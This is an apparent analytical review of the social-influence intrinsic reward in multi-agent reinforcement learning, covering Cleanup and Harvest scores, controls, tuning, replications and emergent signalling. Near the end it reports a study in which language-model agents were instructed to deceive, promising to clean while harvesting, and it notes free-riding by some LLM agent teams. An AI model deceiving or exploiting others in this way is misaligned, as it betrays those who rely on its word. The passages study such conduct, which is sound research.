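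In Cleanup, the influence agents did best when the game's reward had zero weight in training their messages. They learned what messages to send only from the influence reward, while the control agents learned this only from the game's reward. The experiment therefore compared two incentives for sending messages, and influence worked better. This is a stronger result than if influence had only helped as a supplement to the game's reward.

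The MOA experiment needed a control because learning to predict what others will do can improve an agent even if it never uses the predictions. Training the MOA may teach the image-processing layer, which it shares with the policy, to pick out features of the scene that also help the policy. Researchers call prediction used this way an *auxiliary task*. The control agents had an MOA and saw what the others had just done, but received no reward for influence. They earned more collective reward than plain A3C agents but less than the influence agents.

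Together, the controls make it unlikely that the extra information or network parts explain the whole gain. But they don't test whether a different bonus would have worked as well. With an MOA, for example, the influence reward also encourages agents to stay close together. A control that rewarded only proximity would have separated the two effects.

### The scores

Jaques and colleagues list the following final scores.

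| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with an MOA | 392 | 588 |

All six influence scores are higher than the A3C score for the same game. The basic version slightly more than doubled the A3C score in both games. The MOA version more than quadrupled it in Cleanup but raised it by only 21% in Harvest. The list leaves out the controls, whose results appear only as curves, so it cannot show how much of each gain remains after accounting for the extra inputs and network parts.

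No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games. The basic and message versions scored higher than inequity aversion in Harvest but lower in Cleanup, while the MOA version scored higher in Cleanup but lower in Harvest. Inequity aversion's two scores presumably come from different kinds of agent rather than a single method, since guilt works best in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

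Jaques and colleagues consider the influence agents' scores impressive because these agents, unlike inequity-averse agents, cannot see everyone's rewards. This argument is strongest for the MOA version, which needs only what an agent can observe. That version scored 43% higher than inequity aversion in Cleanup but 22% lower in Harvest. The argument is weaker for the basic version, which got the top score in Harvest, because its reward depends on access to the influencees' networks. Outside a simulation, that access would be at least as hard to arrange as access to their rewards.

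The lead in Harvest may also reflect fewer fines rather than more apples. Fines are subtracted from collective reward, and each hit lowers it by 51 points. The basic version led by 323 points, so if the scores are totals per episode, about six hits would account for the difference. Since envious agents in Harvest lose so much to fines, an influence group could have scored higher without conserving apples any better. Counts of apples eaten would settle this, and Hughes and colleagues published such counts for their own agents.

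It is also hard to say why the MOA version scored twice as high as the basic version in Cleanup. Any of three differences could have raised the score: the MOA agents trained for 200 million more steps, they learned an auxiliary task, and all five were rewarded for influence.

### One influencer in Cleanup

The basic version scored 190 in Cleanup, using groups with a single influencer. In one high-scoring run, the influencer's movements came to signal whether apples had grown. The other four agents, the influencees, also received the influence reward, so they were rewarded for changing their behaviour in response to the influencer, in addition to any benefit from the information itself.

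The experiment therefore does not show what a reward for influencing others would achieve in Cleanup without an added reward for the influencee. Jaques and colleagues say only that rewarding the influencee "sometimes helps". They left this reward out of the other two experiments because agents could not train independently with it. The basic version's best setting in Harvest, which had three influencers, is a cleaner test because it did not reward influencees.

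The influence reward was also large enough to compete with the reward from apples. The best Cleanup runs used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and an influence weight of 0.146. If an influencer affected all four other agents on every step as strongly as in the worked example where it moves half the time, it would earn about 0.044 per step from influence, or 44 over a 1,000-step episode. The average agent in these runs earned 38 from the game. An influencer could therefore have done well by neglecting apples to seek influence, so it counts in the method's favour that the group's earnings from the game still rose.

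### Could tuning explain the gains?

The influence models had more settings to tune than their controls. The published best settings list eight tuned values for the influence model and four for the control in the basic experiment, eight and five in the MOA experiment, and eleven and three in the message experiment. However, the control in the message experiment also had a message channel, so it must have had values for settings such as the number of symbols.

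More settings can help because they make the model more flexible, which is a real advantage, or because they provide more chances to get lucky. Suppose a researcher tries 50 equally good combinations whose scores differ only by chance. The best score will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true average. If the researcher reports the score from the same runs used to pick the winner, the result includes that luck. This inflates the scores of controls too, but it inflates a model's score more if the search tries more combinations for it.

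Jaques and colleagues say they kept the comparison fair by matching the size of the search over the settings that all the models share. They also plotted each model's average over its five best combinations of settings, with five random seeds for each combination. The influence models still earned more collective reward, and they conclude that the method is robust to the choice of settings.

The results from the five best combinations of settings make it unlikely that the gains depend on one lucky combination, but they are weaker evidence that the method is robust in general. These five were selected from a large search, and a model with more combinations to choose from would be expected to have a luckier top five as well as a luckier single best. A plot of every combination, including the failures, would show how carefully one has to tune the method for it to work.

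The models also used different values for the settings they have in common, and the differences are hard to explain. In the basic experiment, the influence agents' best entropy bonus was about a seventh of the control agents' in both games. In the message experiment, it was about twelve times the control agents'. Either A3C is not very sensitive to this setting or chance played a large part in which combination of settings performed best. In both experiments, the influence agents and their controls differed in more than the influence reward.

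The MOA experiment is the best single piece of evidence for the method in Cleanup, because it produced the highest score in that game and comes closest to a comparison with everything else held equal. The influence agents and their controls had the same entropy bonus and learning rates, but they differed in how heavily training weighted the MOA's prediction errors and in whether the MOA learned from agents out of view.

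### The missing Harvest runs

Jaques and colleagues excluded every Harvest seed in which one of the five agents never learned to collect apples. That agent's failure to learn made the group's collective reward very high, which they call a spurious solution.

A group can earn more when one member earns nothing because apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. If agents pick the apple at one spot each time it regrows, that spot yields about 50 apples in 1,000 steps in a dense patch but only about 5 if a single apple is left nearby. Five greedy agents may thin a patch that four greedy agents would leave dense. The four can then eat far more in total than the five would have, even without holding back.

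There is good reason to drop such runs, because keeping them would give a model a better score for failing to train one of its agents. But the rule depends on the outcome of a run, and Jaques and colleagues do not say how many runs they dropped, from which models, or whether they replaced them. If they did not replace them, some of the Harvest averages use fewer than five seeds. They cite Hughes and colleagues as a precedent, but neither that paper nor its supplement describes such a rule.

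The rule also catches only complete failures. An agent that learns badly and eats a few apples stays in the results, and the other four still benefit from the lack of competition. To deal with this, Jaques and colleagues also multiplied each collective reward by a measure of equality, 1 − G, where G is the *Gini coefficient*:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is what agent i earned from the game and N is the number of agents. The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, and G is zero if everyone earns the same. The influence models also had the best final results by this measure.

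With five agents the correction is fairly mild. If four earn 200 each and one earns nothing, G is 0.2 and the group's total falls from 800 to 640. A group in which all five earn 130 scores slightly higher, because its total of 650 is not reduced. Whenever one agent earns nothing and the other four earn equal amounts, the correction lowers the total by 20%. The group still scores higher than one with equal earnings if having one fewer harvester raises the total by more than a quarter. The measure also assumes that no agent's total is negative, which may not be true in a game with fines of 50.

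The equality-weighted scores therefore make it less likely that unequal groups produced the gains, but do not rule it out. The Gini coefficients would be more informative, since a high weighted score can come from either a high total or an even split among the agents.

### Fewer competitors or more restraint?

Agents can also reduce competition on purpose. In the version of Harvest that *Gossip Agents* describes, they do this with a time-out beam, which removes its target from the game. Jaques and colleagues used the fining beam, which leaves its target in the game, so their agents could not exclude each other this way.

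Fines might still drive an agent away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues suggest that in Harvest, the behaviour an agent learns in order to avoid a punisher may itself be cooperative. An agent that keeps out of a crowded patch because it expects a fine there reduces the pressure on the apples. But if the punisher stops firing, the agent may return and strip the patch, which an agent that had learned to harvest sustainably would not do.

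Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number is enough to describe a group with mixed interests. They reported several measures, including *sustainability*, the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 if the group eats at a steady rate throughout and about 100 if it strips the orchard in the first 200 steps. Jaques and colleagues published collective reward and its equality-weighted version, but not sustainability.

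Even sustainability does not distinguish restraint from a lack of competitors, since four greedy agents can also make an orchard last. To tell them apart, we would need a record of what each agent did when it could overharvest, such as how often it left the last apple in a patch. Without such a record, we can conclude from the Harvest scores that the influence groups earned more from the orchard than the A3C groups did, but not that the agents learned to spare it.

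Cleanup is less open to this objection, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. A higher score means the group kept the river cleaner, collected more of the apples that grew, or lost less to fines. Hughes and colleagues measured cleaning directly by counting the waste agents removed. A similar count for the influence groups would have shown whether the reward made agents clean more or only made them better at finding apples.

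### Agents rewarded for the whole group

Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that cared directly about the group. Agent k learned from

rₖ = eₖ + η · Σᵢ eᵢ

where eₖ is its own reward from the game, the sum covers the other four agents, and η is the weight it puts on their rewards. They tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. At that weight, an agent that leaves an apple for a neighbour loses only 0.15, and an agent whose cleaning produces one extra apple for somebody else gains 0.85. Most of the conflict between the individual and the group is gone.

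As expected, these agents earned more collective reward in both games, but they divided it very unequally. In Cleanup, at every setting Jaques and colleagues tried, at least one agent finished with zero or negative reward whenever the group scored more than 20. A score of 20 is close to failure, since even the plain A3C groups averaged 89.

An agent with no apples may have spent the episode cleaning the river. The inequality would then result from an efficient division of labour, and the agent that earned the least would be the most cooperative. But the agent may also have done nothing, since an agent that shares in the group's reward benefits from the others' work anyway. Hughes and colleagues call this the *lazy agent* problem. Jaques and colleagues do not say whether the agents that earned nothing in their groups were cleaning or idle.

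The same ambiguity can arise when only some agents are generous. According to *Gossip Agents*, McKee and colleagues found that adding altruistic agents to Harvest could raise the group's total but made payoffs less equal, because selfish agents benefited from the altruists' generosity. The equality-weighted scores suggest that the influence groups did not achieve their high totals entirely by sacrificing equality, but Jaques and colleagues did not publish these scores for the agents with group reward.

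Group reward, like inequity aversion, requires access to other agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues add that agents trained this way may adapt so closely to their partners that they do badly with other agents. This objection could also apply to influence agents. Jaques and colleagues scored all agents with the partners they had trained with, so their results don't show how influence agents would do with new partners.

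## Have other researchers obtained the same gains in Cleanup and Harvest?

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the original experiments at full scale. That would mean training five agents with A3C under the original rules for 300 to 500 million steps, after a similar search for good settings. Researchers have instead tested the influence reward with other learning algorithms, much shorter training or altered games, and their results range from no clear effect to a small gain. These results suggest that the large gains Jaques and colleagues reported don't come quickly or with default settings, but they don't show that the gains were a mistake.

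### Untuned agents in the public code

Several of the later tests use *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, public software that imitates DeepMind's two games. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released it, and some of the DeepMind researchers behind the original games helped with the reproduction. The software includes the MOA, and a single command starts training five agents that have one.

This made the method easy to try, though not in its original form. According to the README file of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, the developers got their results with untuned PPO and had not tested A3C. PPO uses a critic, as A3C does, but it also limits how much each update can change the policy, so it can learn from the same batch of experience several times. The choice of algorithm could matter more for the influence reward than for an ordinary reward. An agent with an MOA has to predict other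 agents that are still learning, so the accuracy of its reward depends partly on how fast their policies change. It is hard to say in advance which algorithm this favours.

Hugo Heemskerk, who later worked on the software, used it for a 2020 thesis at Utrecht University. With untuned PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome, and PPO failed in Harvest. This does not show that intrinsic rewards have no effect, because badly chosen settings can hide a real effect. In the original MOA experiment, for example, the best weight on the influence reward was about four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup, so no single default value would have been close to the best in both games.

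The thesis is more relevant to Jaques and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to different settings. They based this claim on the five best combinations of settings from a large search, which someone using default settings would not have run. Heemskerk's result suggests that the search matters, although the change from A3C to PPO could also explain the result.

### A small gain after a million steps

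The most informative independent test comes from Stanford. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five PPO agents and tuned each method separately with a Bayesian search, which chooses each new combination of settings based on the results so far. Their influence agents followed the MOA version, which had the highest Cleanup score in the original experiments.

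They compared these agents with plain PPO agents and with several alternatives. Curious agents earned a reward for errors in their own predictions of what they would see next, which encouraged them to explore. In another method, called MAPPO, all agents shared a single policy network, and a second network judged their actions using the full state of the game. The remaining agents had a *social value orientation*, or SVO, which is a target for how reward should be divided between an agent and the others. Agent i learns from

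uᵢ = rᵢ − w · | θ* − θᵢ |, where θᵢ = arctan( average reward of the others / rᵢ )

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward from the game, θ* is its target angle and w is the weight of the penalty. A target of 0° favours the agent alone, and one of 45° favours equal rewards. In the best Cleanup groups the targets averaged 75°. At that angle the penalty disappears only when the others earn about 3.7 times as much as the agent. Like inequity aversion, this method requires access to other agents' rewards.

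In Cleanup, plain PPO agents did worst. Influence agents did slightly better, about as well as curious agents. MAPPO and the SVO agents all did better still, and groups with varied SVO targets did best by a large margin.

The tie with curiosity matters because the original experiments had no control group with a different kind of bonus. Curious agents get no reward for affecting each other, yet they did about as well as the influence agents. If the tie held after full training, the most likely explanation for the gain in Cleanup would be that the extra reward makes agents explore more and so discover cleaning sooner. The curious agents also reached their best score earlier, after 348,000 steps, compared with 726,000 for the influence agents.

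Xiang and colleagues also found that the amount of waste a group cleaned correlated strongly with its reward (r = 0.88). In both the curious group and the best SVO group, three agents mostly cleaned and two mostly ate, but the SVO agents were better at their jobs. The curious group had therefore learned a sensible division of labour but not how to do the work well, as one might expect if training stopped too early.

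Training was indeed very short. The table compares it with other training lengths in Cleanup, including the length that *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes as typical of earlier work and the length of the PPO runs in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024).

| Training in Cleanup | Steps | Share of the original MOA run |
|---|---|---|
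| Jaques and colleagues, MOA experiment | 500 million | 100% |
| Jaques and colleagues, other experiments | 300 million | 60% |
| Typical of earlier work, according to *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* | 160 million | 32% |
| *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* | 20 million | 4% |
| Xiang and colleagues | up to 1 million | 0.2% |

Xiang and colleagues used episodes of 2,000 steps in Cleanup, so their agents played at most 500 episodes, while the original MOA agents played about 500,000. Jaques and colleagues also raised the weight of the influence reward gradually, over at least 20 million steps. If the increase was steady, their influence reward was at no more than a twentieth of its full weight after a million steps, by which point the Stanford test had ended.

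Xiang and colleagues trained their agents only briefly, partly because they lacked the resources for more and partly to find out which agents could adapt quickly. Their result is evidence against the influence reward as a way to make them do so. The best SVO groups needed only 222,000 steps to learn to cooperate in this version of Cleanup, so it was possible within the time allowed. We can infer very little from the result about how well influence agents would do after 500 million steps.

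### Why the Harvest result is hard to read

In Harvest, Xiang and colleagues found no substantial difference between most of the methods, though MAPPO did significantly worse. They explain this by calling Harvest a game of pure motives, in which every agent has an incentive to eat sustainably. That conflicts with Harvest's Schelling diagrams, which show that once others strip the patches, an agent does better by joining in.

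Another explanation is that the agents had not trained long enough for the dilemma to appear. Agents early in training eat too slowly to exhaust the orchard, and many may still have been at that stage after a thousand episodes. The influence agents reached their best score at 966,000 steps, almost at the end of training, so they may still have been improving.

The way Xiang and colleagues chose which scores to report could also hide an effect. They divided training into 200 stages of 5,000 steps and reported each method's results from its best stage. If plain PPO agents improved, then learned to overharvest and collapsed, their reported score would come from before the collapse. The comparison would then miss the benefit of an influence reward that prevented the collapse. The plain PPO agents reached their best score at 594,000 steps, earlier than the influence agents. That fits this explanation,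 but random variation between stages could easily produce the same gap.

Picking the best of 200 stages also raises every score through luck, especially for methods with erratic scores. Xiang and colleagues evaluated each method over five episodes but do not state how many separate groups they trained with it. This matters because, when they varied the SVO targets, some groups settled into very productive behaviour while others stayed well below that level. If each method's score came from only one or two groups, small differences such as the one between influence and plain PPO could be due to chance.

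### A rerun with different rules

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Tsinghua University compared their own method with the influence reward. They studied agents that can reward or punish each other by giving up some of their own reward. These agents face a second dilemma, because each does best if it leaves the rewarding and punishing to others. The researchers propose training agents that behave alike in the game to reward and punish alike too.

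This appears to have been a fair test of influence, because Dong and colleagues used code provided by the method's developers, with settings already tuned on the public version of the games, and ran five seeds. They report that their own method learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps, while the baselines either failed to cooperate or alternated between cooperating and not. They write that influence can produce cooperation but needs many samples, typically 100 million.

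However, Dong and colleagues cite the figure of 100 million from Jaques and colleagues and did not measure it themselves. Jaques and colleagues' own runs were at least three times as long. Dong and colleagues say where they got the code and settings for the influence agents, but not how long they trained the agents. If they stopped after a few million steps, a poor score would be unsurprising, and the test could not distinguish a slow method from one that doesn't work.

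They also changed the games for every method they tested. Agents always faced up and could no longer turn. Episodes of Cleanup lasted 50 or 100 steps, depending on the map, instead of 1,000. In the five-agent version, apples stopped growing only when waste covered 99% of the river. In Harvest, apples were much more likely to regrow, as the table shows.

| Apples within two cells | Original chance per step (average wait) | Chance in Dong and colleagues (average wait) |
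|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (never) | 0 (never) |
| 1 | 0.005 (200 steps) | 0.05 (20 steps) |
| 2 | 0.02 (50 steps) | 0.08 (12.5 steps) |
| 3 or more | 0.05 (20 steps) | 0.1 (10 steps) |

Thinning a dense patch until each spot has a single neighbouring apple makes regrowth ten times slower under the original rules, but only twice as slow under the new ones. Greedy agents therefore do much less damage until they eat the last apple in a patch, so holding back before then helps the group less. The influence agents' settings were tuned on the public games and may not have suited these altered ones.

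Inequity aversion, one of the other baselines, had worked in both games in its original experiments, but here it was unstable in Cleanup with five agents and failed to produce cooperation in Harvest with ten. Since this established method also did badly, the altered rules or the length of training may explain both its results and those of the influence agents.

When Dong and colleagues removed the part of their method that makes similar agents give similar rewards, it did worse than every baseline, including the influence reward, in Cleanup with five and with ten agents. This isn't evidence that the influence reward helped, because purely selfish agents also outperformed the weakened method.

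### Scores borrowed from other papers

Another comparison, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), involved no new runs of the influence method. Yang, Li and colleagues developed agents that learn to reward each other for useful behaviour, using a method called LIO ("learning to incentivize others"). An LIO agent works out how a reward will change what the recipient learns, and adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own reward from the game.

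In Cleanup, pairs of LIO agents earned more than pairs of inequity-averse agents. To compare LIO with influence indirectly, Yang and colleagues took scores from earlier papers on the original five-agent game, where inequity aversion had reached about 250 after 160 million steps and influence about 200 after 300 million. From these two comparisons, they inferred that LIO probably compares well with influence too, provided both methods use the same learning algorithm.

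The second step of this argument depends on which influence score is used. A score of 200 after 300 million steps matches the basic version of the method, for which Jaques and colleagues list a final score of 190. Their MOA version reached 392 after 500 million steps, well above the 275 they list for inequity aversion. With the MOA score, influence ranks above inequity aversion instead of below it, so the argument no longer works.

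The first step is also weak, because Yang and colleagues tested LIO on much smaller problems. Their maps measured 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, episodes lasted 50 steps, and each agent could see the whole map. Even the ordinary agents learned to clean there, though they then competed for the apples. When Dong and colleagues ran LIO, its agents learned to cooperate in groups of three, but it was less effective in larger groups. LIO beat inequity aversion in a group of two, but that doesn't show it would do so in a group of five.

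Yang and colleagues accept that influence agents outperform standard agents in Cleanup, but they base this on the original paper, so it is not further evidence that the gain is real. They were also not entirely separate from the original team, since Edward Hughes co-wrote both papers.

### Newer studies leave the method out

Researchers still test new ideas in Cleanup and Harvest, but recent papers tend to compare those ideas with methods other than the influence reward. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, includes SVO and several versions of PPO and MAPPO. It also includes a method in which agents exchange part of their rewards and one that treats the team's value as the sum of its members' values. It does not include the influence reward.

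Some studies from 2026 also leave the influence reward out of their experiments. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) starts from inequity aversion and SVO, and mentions influence only as related work. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses plain PPO agents and agents that see everyone's true rewards as baselines. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes the influence reward but compares its method only with standard actor-critic agents and inequity aversion. That paper carries the label of a 2022 conference, so these comparisons may have been chosen several years before it was published.

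The omission is surprising in two of these cases. Demir and colleagues want agents to cooperate using only local information, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* replaces other agents' true rewards with each agent's own estimates. Jaques and colleagues proposed the MOA version for a similar reason, so it would have been an obvious comparison.

Computing demands may explain part of the gap. Dong and colleagues needed about 115 hours on one graphics card to train ten agents with their own method for 5 million steps. At that speed, 300 million steps would take 6,900 hours, or more than nine months, for a single seed. Running many copies of the game in parallel, as A3C does, shortens training but requires more hardware. Software as fast as *SocialJax* now makes a full-length test much more practical than it was in 2021.

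DeepMind also ran agents trained with the original algorithm, A3C, in Melting Pot, a larger collection of social games, but Guo and colleagues point out that the code for those agents is not public. A3C is untested in the public version of Cleanup and Harvest, so a faithful replication would probably have to begin by showing that a new A3C program reproduces the scores of the plain agents. Otherwise, a low score with the influence reward could simply mean that the new program learns poorly.

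A replication would also need better controls than the original had. Xiang and colleagues' curious agents would be one good control. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses another: to check whether a gain comes from the social part of the reward, it includes agents whose own reward is rescaled without any information about the other agents. The equivalent for influence would be agents that receive a bonus of the same average size as the influence reward, regardless of their effect on others.

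Finally, a new test could include the counts of behaviour that the original results lack. *SocialJax* already counts the river tiles that agents clean and the apples they leave unpicked. The later *OpenSocialJax* experiments with language models show how such counts can change the interpretation of a result. When fewer members of a team clean, the rest may be free-riding or the team may have divided up the work. To distinguish between these explanations, Guo and colleagues added up all the waste each team removed. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents removed nearly as much as before and their returns held up, which suggests specialisation, whereas teams of GPT-6-Sol agents removed noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

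## Did the agents learn to signal to each other?

Jaques and colleagues describe two kinds of signalling. In the basic version of their method, an influencer's movements in Cleanup came to show whether apples had grown. In the second experiment, agents sent each other symbols over a message channel. Both kinds of signal appear to have carried information, but there is less evidence that other agents used it to get more reward.

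*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines separate terms for sending and receiving messages. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend in some way on what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if other agents' messages change its behaviour. Either can occur without the other, as when an agent announces its every move to agents that ignore it, or reacts to meaningless symbols.

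### A code made of movements

To find out how the influence reward helped, Jaques and colleagues inspected trajectories, the step-by-step records of play, from high-scoring models. In one Cleanup run, a single influencer played with four influencees. The influencees kept moving around while they waited for apples. The influencer crossed the map only to pursue an apple and otherwise stayed in place. Its only two movements were "turn left", which rotates the agent on the spot, and "move right", which takes it one cell to the right.

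Any agent that knew the influencer's current action could therefore tell whether it had found an apple. The influencees received that action as an input, so they didn't even need to see the influencer. Jaques and colleagues published two moments of high influence from this game:

- At step 49, the influencer moved right, towards an apple outside another agent's field of view. The move implied that an apple was there, and the other agent's action probabilities changed.
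- A third agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether any apples had grown as a result. The influencer had the whole apple patch in view and kept turning left, which implied that none had.

Such a code uses two actions, so it conveys at most one bit per step. Jaques and colleagues compare it to the waggle dance of honeybees and report the same effect in Harvest.

At these two moments, the influencer signalled and the influencee responded to the signal, because high influence means that the influencee's action probabilities would have been different if the influencer had acted differently.

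The influence reward may also explain why the influencer stood still so much. Cleanup has no penalty for moving, so an agent with nothing to eat could wander. But if the influencer had wandered, "move right" would no longer have indicated an apple, and the other agents would have had less reason to respond to it.

However, Jaques and colleagues chose these two moments because influence was high, from play they chose because the score was high. They do not count how often influencees responded this way or how many apples the influencees gained by it. In the best Cleanup setting, the influencees also earned a reward for being influenced, so they had a reason to respond even when the information was useless to them. The benefit to the group is clearer at the second moment than at the first. At the second, an agent at the river learns that no apples have grown, so it should probably keep cleaning.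 At the first, an agent learns of an apple the influencer is already chasing, and may only end up competing for it.

### A channel for messages

Encouraged by the movement code, Jaques and colleagues tried the influence reward on an explicit message channel. Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they are free to send and don't bind the sender. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, in theory, cheap talk reveals less as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. Several experiments had also found that selfish learning agents don't use such a channel effectively. The agents' interests partly conflict in Cleanup and Harvest, so it is difficult for them to learn to communicate there.

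Each agent sends one symbol per step. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training. The best runs used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

The output that chooses the symbols has its own critic, separate from the one for moves. It learns from αe + βc, where e is still the game's reward and c is now the influence of the symbol:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, zⱼ) ‖ Σₘ p(aⱼ | m, zⱼ) · p(m | zⱼ) ]

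Here mₖ is the symbol agent k sent, aⱼ is agent j's action on the *next* step, and the inner sum runs over every symbol k could have sent. This is the original formula with a symbol in place of an action.

In the best Harvest runs, α was 1 and β was 4.8, so the symbol output received almost as much reward for one nat of influence as for five apples. In the best Cleanup runs, α was 0 and β was 2.8, so the symbol output was rewarded only for influence. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train agents to communicate effectively.

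Setting α to zero may have helped by removing a conflict of interest. A sender rewarded for collecting apples has a reason to hide them from the others. If the symbol output isn't rewarded for apples, revealing where they are doesn't reduce its reward, and it gains influence if the others respond. On this reading, the Cleanup result shows that agents' messages can become informative when the part of the network that writes them gets no reward from the game itself, but it doesn't show that selfish agents will share information.

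### Must an influential message be useful?

Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent can gain influence through messages only by giving the listener useful information. Nothing forces the listener to respond to a symbol, and the part of it that chooses moves is trained only on the game's reward. If responding doesn't help the listener earn more, it can learn to ignore the symbol, and the sender then loses its influence reward. The argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that the two agents interact repeatedly, because the listener needs time to learn to ignore an unreliable sender.

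The argument has a gap when the listener has several equally good actions. Suppose an agent waiting for apples turns left after one symbol and right after another. Turning doesn't lower its reward from the game, so that reward doesn't discourage the response. The sender can earn up to 0.69 nats per step from this listener by using the two symbols equally often, even though its messages are useless. The entropy bonus, which rewards agents for randomness, discourages such fixed responses, but its weight for moves was small in the best runs, about 0.003 in Cleanup and 0.002 in Harvest. Harmless responses may therefore persist, even though training should tend to remove harmful ones.

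The argument also depends heavily on the listener's ability to learn. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested communication among language-model agents in a simplified game based on Cleanup. In each of 30 rounds, four agents chose between harvesting and cleaning. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so at least two agents had to clean to keep it from building up. All the agents were copies of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. In some groups, the researchers instructed one agent to deceive the others for its own benefit. The table gives average payoffs per round.

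| Other three agents | Channel | Deceiver | Each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to exploit anyone | Closed | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Told not to exploit anyone | Open | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Given no hidden motive | Closed | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Given no hidden motive | Open | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had promised to clean. The other agents cleaned in 62–63% of rounds without a communication channel and in 71–78% with one. Communication therefore seems to have changed their behaviour and reduced their payoffs, but the group's total payoff rose because the commons was cleaner.

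This doesn't refute Jaques and colleagues, because the language models weren't trained on the game's reward. They could see what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but no learning algorithm made them less responsive when responding lost them apples. But the experiment does show that influential messages can harm listeners that fail to adapt, and that the group's total reward can rise without the listeners benefiting.

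### How Jaques and colleagues measured communication

Jaques and colleagues introduced a measure called *speaker consistency*, which scores how closely an agent's symbols match its own actions. It uses entropy, written H. For one agent, the score is

½ · [ average over symbols of (1 − H(action | symbol) / H_max) + average over actions of (1 − H(symbol | action) / H_max) ]

where H_max is the largest entropy possible. The score is 1 if each action always goes with its own symbol, and 0 if symbols and actions are unrelated. Suppose an agent has two equally common actions and two symbols, and sends the matching symbol 90% of the time. The score is then about 0.53.

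Agents with the influence reward scored higher than the control agents. Jaques and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign of less ambiguous communication. But the communication need not be honest, because an agent that always announced the opposite of what it did would also get a perfect score.

A different kind of dishonesty does lower such scores. Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated how much a message revealed about the sender's next action in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages revealed about 0.5 bits when they came from agents without instructions to deceive, but only 0.02 bits when they came from deceivers, which promised cooperation most of the time whatever they were about to do.

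Another measure, *instantaneous coordination*, is the mutual information between one agent's symbol and a listening agent's next action. A second version uses the first agent's action instead of its symbol. Jaques and colleagues pooled all the steps of play and reported the highest value for any pair of agents.

The control agents showed almost no coordination through symbols. The influence agents showed a lot, but only on steps with high influence. An agent's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues infer that listeners respond only when a message is useful, and that averaging over the whole game hides this.

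The researchers also tested whether agents benefit from being influenced. They sampled 100 training conditions with different settings and seeds, and normalised each agent's reward and the influence it received relative to the other agents in its group. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

### Signalling that nobody listens to

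Lowe and colleagues tested whether a measure like speaker consistency can detect communication. They used simple games in which two agents each chose one action, and each agent had a table that determined its reward. The researchers filled the tables with new random numbers every round, and both agents could see both tables. The agents took turns sending a symbol, then acted at the same time. Their interests only partly overlapped. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, and four, six or ten symbols.

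After training, the agents' symbols gave some information about their upcoming actions. Speaker consistency, which Lowe and colleagues calculated as plain mutual information, was 0.19 nats in the smallest game, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. One agent's policy seemed to clearly announce its next move.

The researchers then repeated the training with changes that should have prevented any communication. In one version, they replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. In another, they never trained the output that chose the symbols. In a third, they gave each agent a separate network for its messages.

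| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Symbol output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to speaker consistency and didn't hurt the agents' rewards. In the smallest game, rewards averaged 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. The match between symbols and actions developed just as strongly when no real message ever arrived, so it could not have developed because it was useful.

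The last two rows of the table suggest the cause. In the normal design, the outputs for actions and symbols share the layers below them. Training makes those layers respond differently to situations that call for different actions. Because the symbol output uses the same layers, it will tend to produce different symbols in those situations, even if its own weights are random. With a separate message network, most of the effect disappeared.

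To test whether agents responded to messages, Lowe and colleagues changed the symbol an agent received and recalculated its action probabilities, similar to how the influence reward is calculated. Their version of the score has a minimum above zero, and the average exceeded this minimum by only 0.022 in the smallest game and by less in the larger ones. The agents probably ignored the symbols because they could already predict each other's actions from the payoff tables. A network trained to predict the opponent's action did about as well without the message as with it.

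Lowe and colleagues show that instantaneous coordination can also make the opposite error and miss real listening. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully, and the listener's best reply depends on which of two equally common games they are playing.

| | Reply to "1" | Reply to "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Game B | Action 2 | Action 1 |

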